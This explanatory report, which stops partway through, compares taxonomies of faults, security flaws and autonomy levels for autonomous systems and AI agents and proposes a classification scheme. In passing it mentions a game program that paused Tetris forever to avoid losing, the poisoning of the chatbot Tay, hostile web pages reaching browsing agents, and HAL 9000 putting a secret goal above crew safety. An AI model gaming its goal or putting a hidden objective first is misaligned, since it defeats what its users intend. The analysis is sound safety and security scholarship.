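# Classifying unintended behaviour and cyber vulnerabilities in autonomous systems by origin, consequence and level of autonomy

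## What counts as unintended behaviour, and when is it a cyber vulnerability?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions towards a goal, in conditions that nobody fully specified in advance. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, robot vacuum cleaners and AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by browsing the web, running code or operating other software. Such systems sometimes do things that their designers and operators did not intend. Safety and security engineers often study the same flaw, but safety engineers usually treat the resulting behaviour as an accident and look for its cause, while security engineers ask whether somebody could trigger it on purpose.

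Most of the terms are illustrated by an example in *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Wojton and Porter, 2020), a set of slides from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit research corporation. A vehicle has the goal of staying on the road. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detects no sharp rise in the ground ahead, so the vehicle selects the procedure "straight ahead". The example is a diagram, not a recorded accident, and the slides don't include an outcome. If the road ended there in a flush verge with no kerb, the vehicle would drive off the road.

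### From fault to failure

The lidar may have worked correctly, since there was no sharp rise to detect. The problem was a rule, written by programmers or learned by a model, that treats a rise as the sign of a road edge.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a vocabulary that covers both accidents and attacks. A *fault* is the cause of an error, an *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Here, the fault is the rule about rises, the error is an internal map that shows drivable ground where the road has stopped, and the failure is the vehicle leaving the road.

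The fault was present on every earlier trip, but it was dormant on streets with kerbs and became active only when the vehicle met an edge without a rise. Avižienis and colleagues call the input that activates a dormant fault its activation pattern. *Trigger* is a shorter word for this that also covers conditions and actions. Some triggers are easy to reproduce, but in large and complex software, most of the faults that survive development depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which makes them hard to find by testing.

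Wojton and Porter use the road edge to make a related point about tests. One of their graphs plots the probability that the vehicle avoids the edge against the edge's visual contrast, and another plots it against the rise in elevation. Kerbs tend to have both high contrast and a rise in elevation, so a team that varied only the contrast could wrongly conclude that the vehicle avoids edges it can see. If the vehicle responds to elevation instead, it would fail to avoid a brightly painted edge that lies flat. To predict a failure, testers need to know which feature determines the vehicle's decision.

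An error need not end in a failure. A second sensor may contradict the first, or the vehicle may turn onto another road before it reaches the verge, and the bad map is then overwritten. The chain repeats at different scales, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. A perception module that reports open road has failed, and its report is a fault for the route-planning module. This is why Avižienis and colleagues call a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. An investigator could stop at the rule, at the training data that contained no flush verges, or at the manager who approved the data, and the definitions do not specify which to choose.

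### When the specification is met and the system still fails

The vehicle's written specification might have required it to follow the lane and stop for any kerb above a certain height. The vehicle did exactly that at the verge. Avižienis and colleagues still count the event as a failure, because they judge service against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than against its specification. If the specification left something out or rested on an unwarranted assumption, the fault is in the specification. They accept that, as a result, failures "can be subjective and disputable". People may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

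Counting only departures from the specification seems worse than also counting departures from what people wanted but didn't write down. The narrower rule would exclude the vehicle at the verge and the game-playing program, on Wojton and Porter's list of lessons, that paused Tetris forever, which avoids losing but is not what anybody wants from a Tetris player. An engineer could still fairly object that including unwritten wishes makes failure a matter of hindsight, since no test can certify a system against them.

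Autonomous systems widen the gap between purpose and written specification. The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of researchers and engineers that advises the service, described the problem in its terms of reference for *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2019). As inputs and adaptations multiply, a system can have a nearly infinite number of states. The full range of its behaviour can then be unknowable, and the intended range may also be imprecise. Calling behaviour "unintended" therefore requires a judgement about purpose, and an analyst should be able to say whose purpose. Designers, operators and bystanders who want different things will disagree about what counts as a failure, and better definitions won't remove that disagreement.

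Surprise is a poor test of whether behaviour is unintended. Wojton and Porter cite move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol. Hardly anyone expected the move, but it was a good one. Harm doesn't work as a test either. A missile that destroys its assigned target behaves as intended even though it does a great deal of harm, and a robot vacuum cleaner that stalls under a sofa has failed without hurting anyone.

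### The same weakness, by accident or by attack

Someone who wants the vehicle off the road might only need to present it with an edge that its rule misses, without breaking into its software.

Outside events like these usually damage a system only if something inside it allows them to. Avižienis and colleagues call this a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. Their external faults include radiation, power surges and operators' wrong settings as well as intruders, and they note that an intrusion closely resembles a physical disturbance that "exploits" missing shielding. In one of their examples, an attacker heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer, causing errors that bypass the software's security. A broken cooling fan could presumably corrupt the same memory without anyone intending harm.

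Security engineers tend to use "vulnerability" more narrowly. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, from the University of York, describe it as a weakness that somebody can exploit to attack assets. Here, a weakness is any fault inside a system that lets some condition or action cause a failure. The rule about rises is a weakness wherever the vehicle goes, but it is a vulnerability only where an attacker can arrange the trigger or lead the vehicle to one. That may be impossible on a fenced test track with trusted staff and easy on a public road, even though the code is the same.

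By the Board's usage, a weakness can be a cyber vulnerability even if the attacker never touches the computer. The Board's terms of reference include, among cyber techniques, inserting artifacts into a system's input data and attacking its decision processes. A doctored scene that reaches the planner through the lidar plausibly belongs in the first category.

Attackers usually exploit weaknesses that were not created maliciously. Avižienis and colleagues, whose scheme sorts faults by eight viewpoints, classify the typical software flaw behind an exploit, such as a failure to check the length of an input, as an internal, human-made fault that is neither malicious nor deliberate. Other weaknesses are deliberate but not malicious, as when a company leaves protections thin to save money or make a product easier to use. A developer can also plant a flaw maliciously. An accident is therefore some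 evidence about security, because it shows that a trigger exists, but it does not show that an attacker could produce the trigger at will. That may be very hard if the fault depends on a rare combination of circumstances.

### Measuring autonomy

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. It classes a kettle that switches itself off as automatic, and uses "autonomous" for systems that work in open environments, with very many options and uncertainty about which to choose. A system's *level of autonomy* depends on how many decisions it makes without a person and how much chance a person has to intervene.

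Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, try to put this into mathematics. They divide time into steps and record whether the user sends the system any input in each step. A system that needs input at every step is non-autonomous, and one that never needs any is fully autonomous. Most systems fall between, and for those they use a ratio:

α = (number of steps without user input) / (total number of steps)

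If the user intervenes every other minute, α is 0.5. If the user intervenes once in a million minutes, or about every 1.9 years, α is 0.999999. The measure is simple, but it ignores what each intervention contains, so a nudge on a joystick counts the same as a new destination. It also captures independence from the user but not how much there is to decide, so an alarm clock scores very high, as Kugele and colleagues concede.

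Practical scales instead describe the person's role. The best known is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, usually called J3016. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after what the user does. The table compares the two scales, but the same level number does not mean the same degree of autonomy in both.

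| Level | Driving (SAE International) | AI agents (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation: the person drives | No such level |
| 1 | Driver assistance: the system steers or controls speed | Operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Partial: the system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
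| 3 | Conditional: the system does all the driving in stated conditions, and a person stands by to take over | Consultant: the agent leads, and the user gives feedback and direction |
| 4 | High: the system also handles its own emergencies in stated conditions | Approver: the user steps in only to clear a blockage or sign off an action |
| 5 | Full: the system can drive wherever a human driver could | Observer: the user can read the logs and press an off switch |

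The "stated conditions" are what engineers call the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighbourhood in good weather. Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when something breaks or the vehicle leaves its domain. At Level 3, a waiting person should take over, and if that person does not, the vehicle may do something like stop in its lane. At Level 4, the system has to bring itself to a condition of minimal risk, even after a complete loss of power.

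Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels of autonomy by keeping the agent, its tools and the user's request the same at each level. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 3 the agent draws up the plan, then asks the user which areas of literature deserve a closer look. At Level 4 it asks for little beyond passwords and approval of the report's format, and at Level 5 it simply delivers the report.

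Both scales rate the role that designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature. That driver still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A level is therefore not evidence that anyone supervised the system. Levels apply to features rather than whole machines, because one car can offer several features and the level depends on which one is engaged.

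Level 5 means different things for driving and for agents. In driving, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 removes the limits on where the system works but changes nobody's role. For agents, the same step takes away the user's means of steering. An occupant of a Level 5 car never needs to drive but may still be able to, whereas the user of a Level 5 agent can only switch it off. A finding about "Level 5 systems" in one field is therefore of little use in the other. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the driving scale, also notes concerns about its clarity.

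### Capability and reach

A system can be very capable and have little autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before each action. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil base a company procedure on this distinction. They grade what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what it may do on another. Reviewers assess capability first, which sets the highest level they can permit, and then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at the lowest level, they send the application back for redesign. The paper describes a data-engineering agent in use at the company that rated high on capability but received a lower permission level.

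*Reach* is a separate concept that covers the people, property and other systems a system's actions can affect. Feng and colleagues use a similar concept, agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with a browser and a code editor that must ask before acting has low autonomy and high agency.

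Published scales do not always separate these. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, use one five-level scale to rate how general an agent's functions are, who controls when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can use. A single scale may be adequate for legal liability, which is their interest, but it would be a poor way to test whether autonomy makes failures worse, because an agent could rise a level by gaining web access while its user's control stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues' scale has a milder version of this problem, since its permission levels widen from a local task to a whole organisation as human control decreases.

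Measurements of autonomy have the same weakness. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability. As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose that testers run an agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until it passes a threshold. The agent's level reflects the least help it needed to pass. But this procedure still seems to measure capability, because a stronger model needs less help and would be rated as more autonomous even if its designers had built it to ask permission at every turn.

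### The Air Force study

In memos that Inside Defense dates to 14 November 2019, the Secretary of the Air Force directed the Scientific Advisory Board to study unintended behaviours in autonomous systems. The charter's background section mentions failures in airport luggage handling and self-driving cars, and says adversaries may cause further unintended behaviour through cyber techniques. The Board was to identify the main classes of such behaviour and of cyber vulnerabilities, trace them to three possible origins (software design, operating environment and system use), and assess their consequences and the effect of the level of autonomy. It was also to survey past cases, review methods for detecting and avoiding such behaviour, and recommend research, including how well the improvements would stand up to an adversary's countermeasures.

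The Board discussed its results on 6 November 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Scientific Advisory Board to Wrap Up 2020 Studies* (2020), which called the study "secretive". The terms of reference had scheduled a report for that December, but the Board does not appear to have released it. The public abstract gives recommendations but no list of classes.

Wojton and Porter's slides, presented to the Board in February 2020, are public, but they are advice to the study, not its findings. Wojton and Porter urge testers to build and check models of what causes a system's decisions, to record those decisions throughout its service life, and to test how systems interact with one another. For systems that keep learning in service, they suggest starting from the way people earn and renew certificates. A table of lessons and examples near the end pairs biased data with Amazon's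 hiring tool, poisoned data with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, insufficient redundancy with the Boeing 737 Max crashes, and the limits of operator supervision with a fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The table lists honest mistakes and hostile acts in the same column, and does not sort the cases by origin, grade their consequences or record each system's level of autonomy.

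## How have faults and security flaws been classified, and can a case have just one class?

Engineers have sorted computer faults and security flaws into classes since at least the 1970s, mostly in machines that made few decisions of their own. Several schemes aimed to put each flaw in exactly one class, which proved hard even for flaws in a few lines of code. Classifying failures in autonomous systems is unlikely to be easier, because designers, operators, outsiders and the weather can all contribute to a single failure.

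### Eight questions about a fault

The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, which is also the source of the terms fault, error and failure, classifies every fault from eight viewpoints, each a question with two possible answers.

| Viewpoint | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| When the fault arises | During development, or during use |
| Where it lies | Inside the system, or outside it |
| What causes it | Nature, or people |
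| What it affects | Hardware, or software |
| The person's objective | Malicious, or not |
| The person's intent | Deliberate, or not |
| The person's capability | Accident, or incompetence |
| How long it lasts | Permanent, or transient |

Eight questions with two answers each would give 2⁸ = 256 combined classes, but not every question applies to every fault. A cosmic ray has no objective, intent or competence, so natural faults skip three of the questions. Malicious faults skip intent and capability, because the objective already settles them. That leaves four open questions for natural faults, four for malicious ones and six for everything else that people cause:

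2⁴ + 2⁴ + 2⁶ = 16 + 16 + 64 = 96

Avižienis and colleagues excluded other combinations for practical reasons. For example, natural faults affect only hardware in this scheme, and an external fault can arise only once the system is in use. They considered 31 combinations likely: 5 natural, 6 malicious and 20 that people cause without malice. They acknowledged that others might be identified later.

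The total of 31 classes depends partly on which questions they asked. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) describes an earlier version by Jean-Claude Laprie, who co-wrote the taxonomy, with five viewpoints and 17 classes. Avižienis and colleagues added the question about capability in 2004 because some very harmful mistakes come from people or organisations that lack the competence for the job. Their example is the $1.5 billion wasted on an abandoned replacement for the US air traffic control system. They concede that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to tell incompetence from accident, so an analyst with only an incident report will often have to leave that question blank.

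The 31 classes fall into three overlapping groups. *Development faults* arise while people build or modify the system, *physical faults* affect hardware, and *interaction faults* come from outside the system during use. Sixteen of the classes belong to two groups. For example, a manufacturing defect in a chip is both a development and a physical fault, and a cosmic ray that corrupts memory is both a physical and an interaction fault.

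For autonomous systems, the interaction group seems too broad. It puts the system's own operators together with weather, power supplies and intruders because all of them lie outside the machine. But a company can train its operators and change their instructions, which it can't do with the weather. The taxonomy's treatment of maintenance is more useful here. Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as development, so a bad software update is a development fault, whereas a wrong setting is an interaction fault. This gives a workable boundary between software design and system use, even when the same technician installs the update and changes the setting.

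Whether a fault is internal or external depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the taxonomy to AI agents that call outside tools through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. If a tool server returns wrong data or nothing at all, its failure is an external fault for the agent. For a company that runs both the agent and the server, the same bug would be internal. An analyst can also draw the boundary around the model alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, the software that builds the model's context, calls tools and tracks progress. A bug in the harness is then internal to the agent but external to the model.

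### How, when and where a flaw got in

Carl Landwehr, who also co-wrote the taxonomy, had taken a simpler approach to security ten years earlier. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) collects 50 flaws that others had already described publicly. It classifies each flaw in three ways: by how it entered the system (its *genesis*), when it entered, and where in the system it appeared.

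| Question | Answers, with the number of flaws |
|---|---|
| How did it enter? | Inadvertently (32), intentionally but without malice (8), maliciously (10) |
| When did it enter? | During development (38), maintenance (3), operation (9) |
| Where is it? | Operating system (35), supporting programs (11), applications (1), hardware (3) |

The genesis question was meant to help people choose defences. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should help. If most of the serious ones are sabotage, it may be better to vet programmers and try to break into the system.

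Because every flaw has three labels, a reader can also compare the labels and find patterns that a single list of causes would hide. Nine of the ten malicious flaws, mostly viruses, entered while the software was in operation, and none of the other 40 flaws did. A team that reviewed code only before release would therefore have missed nearly all the malicious flaws. Landwehr and colleagues warn that the 50 flaws are not a random sample, so the proportions are poor evidence about software in general.

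Landwehr and colleagues gave two of the 50 flaws a second class under genesis, so a flaw could have more than one class even within a single question. One was a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) that secretly added a way past Unix's password check. They classed it as both a Trojan horse (a useful-looking program that abuses its user's rights) and a trapdoor (hidden code that lets somebody bypass security). They also needed a rule for deciding when a flaw was introduced. If the code clearly did what the specification required, they blamed the specification; otherwise they blamed the code. They admit that some of these assignments were difficult.

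The same condition can be a flaw in one system but not in another. Landwehr and colleagues point out that letting users install their own programs seems unsafe on an air traffic control system, while forbidding it on a personal computer would be absurd. They conclude that a taxonomy contains an implicit theory of the things it sorts, because it determines what people record about each case and which cases they treat as alike.

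### Operational, coding and environment faults

Aslam's 1995 Purdue University master's thesis, *A Taxonomy of Security Faults in the Unix Operating System*, divides faults more closely along the lines of software design, operating environment and system use. *Operational faults* are configuration and policy errors. *Coding faults* are mistakes in a program's logic, including omissions. *Environment faults* occur when programmers pay too little attention to the conditions in which the program will run, or when parts of the software behave unexpectedly.

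The next year, *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults* (Aslam, Krsul and Spafford, 1996) rearranged the scheme. It kept coding faults and grouped configuration errors and environment faults as *emergent faults*, in which the software may meet its specification and still cause a problem. For example, in old versions of SunOS, a Unix operating system, the part that launched programs and the part that interpreted commands each worked as specified, but together they could give any user a command session with extra privileges. In a configuration error, some sites had set up a file-transfer service so that anyone on the internet could reach any file on the machine.

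Aslam and colleagues criticised Landwehr and colleagues' taxonomy for its broad categories and unclear criteria, which they thought made it hard to classify a flaw unambiguously. To address this, they wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each class. For an environment fault, one question is whether the error occurs only on a specific machine under a particular configuration. They used the scheme to organise a database of more than 80 faults, and said that the questions could classify each fault unambiguously.

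"Environment" has a slightly odd meaning here, since an environment fault in Aslam's thesis often begins with a programmer's oversight that the surroundings only expose. The vehicle at the flush verge is a similar case. One person could reasonably blame the software, which contains the weakness, and another could blame the road, which triggers it.

### One flaw, several classes

A flaw in xterm, a Unix program that displays a text terminal in a window, shows how serious this problem is. xterm could save a session to a log file, and because it ran with full administrative privileges, it could write to any file on the computer. To prevent abuse, it checked that the user had permission to write to the chosen file before opening the file by name. But Unix looks up the name again when the program opens the file, so an attacker could make the name refer to the system's password file between the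 two steps. xterm would then write the log there, and the attacker could use the altered file to take control of the machine.

Aslam and colleagues classify this flaw as a synchronisation error because the attacker exploits a gap between two operations. But the flaw also meets one of their tests for a different class, access validation errors, because it involves writing to a file outside the user's permitted area.

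Matt Bishop and David Bailey objected in 1996 that such schemes don't give a flaw a unique class, because the class changes with the point of view and the level of abstraction. Bishop repeated the objection in *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (1999) and proposed an alternative. An attack like the one on xterm involves the flawed program, the attacker's program and the operating system. From xterm's side, the flaw is an inadequate access check, because the program never confirms that it is opening the file it checked. From the operating system's side, the flaw is that two operations that belong together can be separated. From the attacker's side, the flaw is the permission to change what a file name refers to, which looks more like a configuration error.

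A flaw's class also depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. The xterm flaw is inconsistent validation at the level of individual system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), because successive calls don't check that the name still refers to the same file. Described more broadly, it is a race between the program and the attacker. More broadly still, it is a logic error that lets somebody delete an object while another program is using it. All three descriptions are true, but they belong to three different classes in RISOS, a 1970s study of operating-system security.

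Bishop applies the different points of view to another flaw, which the Internet worm of 1988 made famous. A Unix program called fingerd accepted a name from another computer without checking its length. A name that was too long could overwrite part of the program's memory and make the computer run the attacker's instructions. The table shows how three schemes would classify this flaw. Protection Analysis was another 1970s project on operating-system flaws.

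| Point of view | Protection Analysis | RISOS | Aslam's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| fingerd | Improper validation | Incomplete parameter validation | Coding fault (boundary condition) |
| The attacker's program | Improper choice of operand | Violable limit | Coding fault (boundary condition) |
| The operating system | Improper isolation of implementation detail | Inadequate authorisation | Environment fault |

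The last column matters most for sorting by origin. The same flaw is a coding fault from the two programs' points of view but an environment fault from the operating system's, because the attack relies on how that type of machine arranges its memory.

Always classifying from one point of view, such as that of the flawed program, would help with fingerd, but people would still have to agree on which program is flawed and how abstractly to describe it. Bishop considers recording a class from each of the three points of view and finds this unsatisfactory too, because the classes overlap and it's often unclear which class to enter for each point of view.

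### Recording several attributes

Bishop instead breaks a vulnerability into the conditions that must all hold for it to exist. The xterm vulnerability requires a gap between checking a file and opening it, and an attacker who can change what the file's name refers to. The fingerd vulnerability has four conditions: the program does not check the length of the input, the user can alter the address to which the program returns, the program does not check that the input looks like a name, and the computer will run data as if it were instructions. Removing any one condition should stop the attack.

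An analyst can then compare vulnerabilities by counting the conditions they share. Bishop calls this number a distance, although a higher number means that two vulnerabilities are more alike. Engineers can also check other programs for the listed conditions. A condition that contributes to several vulnerabilities is a good one to remove first.

Bishop calls it ambiguous to ask whether a vulnerability arises from a coding fault or an environmental fault, because the answer could be both. It is better to ask separately whether each kind of fault contributed. Bishop also rejects "coding fault" as a classification term, because someone can always argue that the program should have checked its environment.

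That last argument seems too strong for autonomous systems. Designers could in principle have prepared a vehicle for almost any road, but classifying every condition they did not prepare for as a coding fault would not show which conditions are dangerous. It is more useful to record the missing preparation and the dangerous condition separately.

Bishop also leaves out whether a flaw was malicious or a mistake, arguing that motives are hard to establish and don't help find new flaws. This makes sense for a tool that scans code, but less sense for comparing accidents and attacks, where an analyst wants to know whether somebody arranged the trigger and might do it again.

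The alternative leaves some problems unsolved. Bishop hypothesizes that every vulnerability has a unique minimal set of conditions. He also suggests that each vulnerability may need three sets, one for each point of view, and says that this area needs more study. Later work has taken a similar direction. *Organizational Structures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a Bugs Framework that the institute is developing to be complete and "orthogonal", meaning that its dimensions are independent of one another.

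### Schemes for AI

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2016) classifies AI systems by how and when they become dangerous. The four causes are deliberate human action, human error, the environment, and changes the system makes to itself independently. Each can act before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. For example, sabotage by a programmer is a deliberate cause before deployment, while a cosmic ray that flips a critical bit in a working system is an environmental cause after deployment.

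The four causes are based on different criteria. "On purpose" describes a motive and "environment" describes where the cause lies, so a hostile act that reaches a system through its surroundings could go under either. The "mistake" category combines designers' bugs with users' badly thought-out commands, which call for different remedies. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most of the problems fit several categories, and places each where it seems most likely to occur. The timing can also be unclear, since dangerous properties may enter at both stages.

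Puscas's 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *AI and International Security*, divides the risks of AI into three types. *Safety risks* are unintended failures that stem from the limits of AI systems. *Cybersecurity risks* are deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts. *Human–machine interaction risks* arise from the people who work with the system, for example when they trust it too much. A separate part of the scheme covers effects on global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and the proliferation of weapons. The scheme improves on Yampolskiy's matrix by separating causes from effects and by including a category for the people who use the system.

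Safety failures and cybersecurity failures differ mostly in whether someone caused them deliberately. Puscas describes a hypothetical reconnaissance drone near a contested border, with navigation software trained partly on simulated trips. Its vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays into a neighbouring country's airspace, where it could be mistaken for an attack. This is a safety failure, but if an enemy had altered the scene to produce the same error, it would presumably be a cybersecurity failure, even though the weakness was the same. If an operator had noticed the drift and trusted the drone anyway, the failure would also involve human–machine interaction. Puscas says that the risks are interrelated and that the boundaries between them are not always clear.

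Some newer schemes record a risk's cause and effects separately. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects descriptions of AI risks from existing frameworks, and its 2026 edition has 1,725 from 74 documents. It labels each risk by who causes it (a human or an AI), whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, and it classifies effects in a separate taxonomy. Each of the three causal labels has an "Other" option, and the paper reports that 21% of the risks coded went into "Other" because the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI. That is a large share for a leftover category, and it suggests that risks often do not fit a choice between human and AI. The figure covers risks described in documents, so it does not measure how often real incidents have mixed causes.

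None of those labels covers autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, coded 695 incidents by type of failure and, separately, by whether the agent had low or high autonomy. All 12 failure types appeared at both levels, so an analyst can't infer a system's autonomy from the type of failure and has to record both.

### A scheme for autonomous systems

The scheme in the next table combines these approaches and is not an established standard. The practice of answering several questions about every case comes from Landwehr and colleagues, and the separation of contributing conditions comes from Bishop. The scheme divides origins into software design, operating environment and system use, as the Air Force study did, but applies that division twice.

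| What to record | Possible answers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the weakness | Software design, operating environment or system use | Finding what to repair |
| Origin of the trigger | Software design, operating environment or system use | Finding what set off the failure |
| Malicious or not | Yes, no or unknown; if yes, whether the malice lay in the weakness, the trigger or both | Comparing accidents with attacks |
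| Consequence | What happened, and to whom or what | Judging severity |
| Level of autonomy | The level of the feature in use, on a named scale | Testing whether autonomy matters |
| Single label, only if needed | The trigger's origin, or software design if both the conditions and the use were within what the designers stated | Counting each case once |

A weakness can come from the designers, from the operating environment (salt air corrodes a sensor) or from system use (an owner grants an agent too many permissions). A trigger can also come from software design, as when hidden code deletes files on a date a programmer chose. If two origins contributed, the analyst should record both.

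For the level of autonomy, Wang and colleagues coded the role people actually held when the failure occurred. This report instead uses the level at which the feature was supposed to operate, and counts a person's failure to supervise as system use. Otherwise, a driver's failure to watch the road would be counted twice, once as negligent use and once as a higher level of autonomy.

Analysts sometimes need one label per case, for instance to draw a chart or to decide which team should investigate. The trigger's origin separates cases better than the weakness's origin, although the weakness is often what engineers will fix. Even failures triggered from outside usually involve an internal weakness, often one from development, so labelling by weakness would put a great many cases under software design and reveal little about what triggered them.

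The exception covers failures in which nothing unusual happened. Suppose the designers of the vehicle at the verge stated that it could drive on rural roads without kerbs, and the owner used it on one as instructed. The flush verge triggered the failure, but the environment was as the designers had described it, so the label is software design. If the designers had said that the vehicle needed kerbs and a construction crew had removed them overnight, the label would be operating environment. If the owner had ignored that restriction and sent the vehicle down a road without kerbs, the label would be system use, because the owner's decision would be the trigger.

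The next table applies the scheme to cases from this section. Only the first two involve autonomous systems, but the others test whether the scheme also works for ordinary security flaws.

| Case | Weakness | Trigger | Malicious? | Consequence | Autonomy | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle at a flush verge, on a road type its designers listed | Software design | Operating environment | No | Vehicle leaves the road | Drives itself; level not stated | Software design |
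| Drone over terrain its designers did not list, which it reached after a storm blew it off course | Software design | Operating environment | No | Drone enters foreign airspace | Navigates itself; level not stated | Operating environment |
| xterm's log file | Software design | System use | Yes, in the trigger | A user takes control of the computer | None | System use |
| File-transfer service open to the internet | System use | Operating environment | Unknown | A stranger reads private files | None | Operating environment |

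(The storm is an addition to Puscas's scenario.)

The last two rows show that a single label can obscure the underlying weakness. Most programmers would call the xterm flaw a coding mistake, yet it is labelled system use because a user triggered the failure by doing something the designers never meant to allow. The label is more misleading for the file-transfer service, where an administrator's careless setting exposed the files but the label refers to the outsider. Anyone who used only the single label to plan training for administrators would overlook this case, so the label should not replace the column for the weakness.

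Attacks also make it harder to say what lies within the designers' stated conditions. An attack should probably count as within those conditions only if the designers claimed that the system could withstand attacks of that kind. Otherwise, nearly every attack on a publicly accessible system could come under software design. For example, if designers say that an AI agent can browse the open web, somebody could argue that they have accepted hostile web pages as a normal condition, since anyone can publish one.

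The more serious objection to the rule is that it depends on what designers choose to state. If two manufacturers sell identical products, the one that states narrower conditions will have fewer failures classified under software design than the one that states broader conditions. Many systems have no stated conditions, so the exception can't apply and their failures are still classified by the trigger's origin. An analyst comparing manufacturers should therefore compare their stated conditions first, or classify by the weakness's origin, which doesn't depend on the wording of a manual.

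## Which unintended behaviours and vulnerabilities come from software design?

Software design here covers everything that developers determine, from the specification to later updates. The weaknesses it introduces fall roughly into five classes: wrong goals in the specification, coding faults, faults in trained models, faults in how the parts fit together, and faults introduced by updates. The classes overlap, and one failure can involve several.

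### Wrong or incomplete goals

A system can meet its specification and still fail, as the program that paused Tetris forever did. In Tetris, the player loses when the stacked blocks reach the top of the screen. Suppose a program chooses actions only by how long they delay a loss. When the stack is almost at the top, placing the next block anywhere leads to a loss within seconds, but pausing delays the loss indefinitely, so the program pauses. This may happen even if the code contains no mistake, because the designers left out a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down, that the program should keep playing.

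Wojton and Porter attribute the case to an ill-defined goal and advise choosing the outcomes for training and testing carefully. The paused program would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only losses, but counting completed rows as well would have revealed the problem immediately.

A goal written as a formula can still produce unintended behaviour. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that an objective function (the formula whose value a program tries to maximise or minimise) requires only that the behaviour score well and does not specify what the behaviour will be. They also distinguish *verification*, which checks a system against its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification captures what people want. A system with the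 wrong goal can pass verification, so validation has to catch the error.

Goals often leave out a standing rule that people take for granted. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, calls a clash between an explicit goal and a default policy or unstated intention "compromised intent". The clash can go unnoticed because the system's model omits some cause and effect, because the harm lies further ahead than the planning software searches, or because some priority allows the software to relax the rule. Atkinson's fictional example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because its secret mission outranks the policy of protecting them. Guaranteed detection of such clashes would take an impractical amount of computing, so planning software relies on rules of thumb about where to look,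 and these can miss some clashes.

### Coding and logic faults

A coding fault is a mistake in instructions that somebody wrote. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a self-driving program that held the latest signals from two sources, the vehicle's own perception and an external feed. The program should have cleared the perception signals when they became too old to trust. Instead it cleared the external signals and kept the stale ones, and developers fixed the fault by changing one variable name.

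That program would have kept running throughout, and it would have behaved normally as long as perception data arrived on time. According to *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), faults in self-driving software rarely crash the program and are more likely to show up in how the vehicle drives. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that generates difficult traffic scenarios in a simulator and checks for bad driving. It exposed 34 bugs in two driving programs and the simulator, and its collision check helped detect 76% of them. A team that relied on error messages would probably have missed many of these bugs.

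### Faults in trained components

In machine learning, developers choose the data and the training objective, and the training procedure produces the system's behaviour from them. Kroll and Berzins argue that the data then imply the specification, so testers have no independent document to verify the system against.

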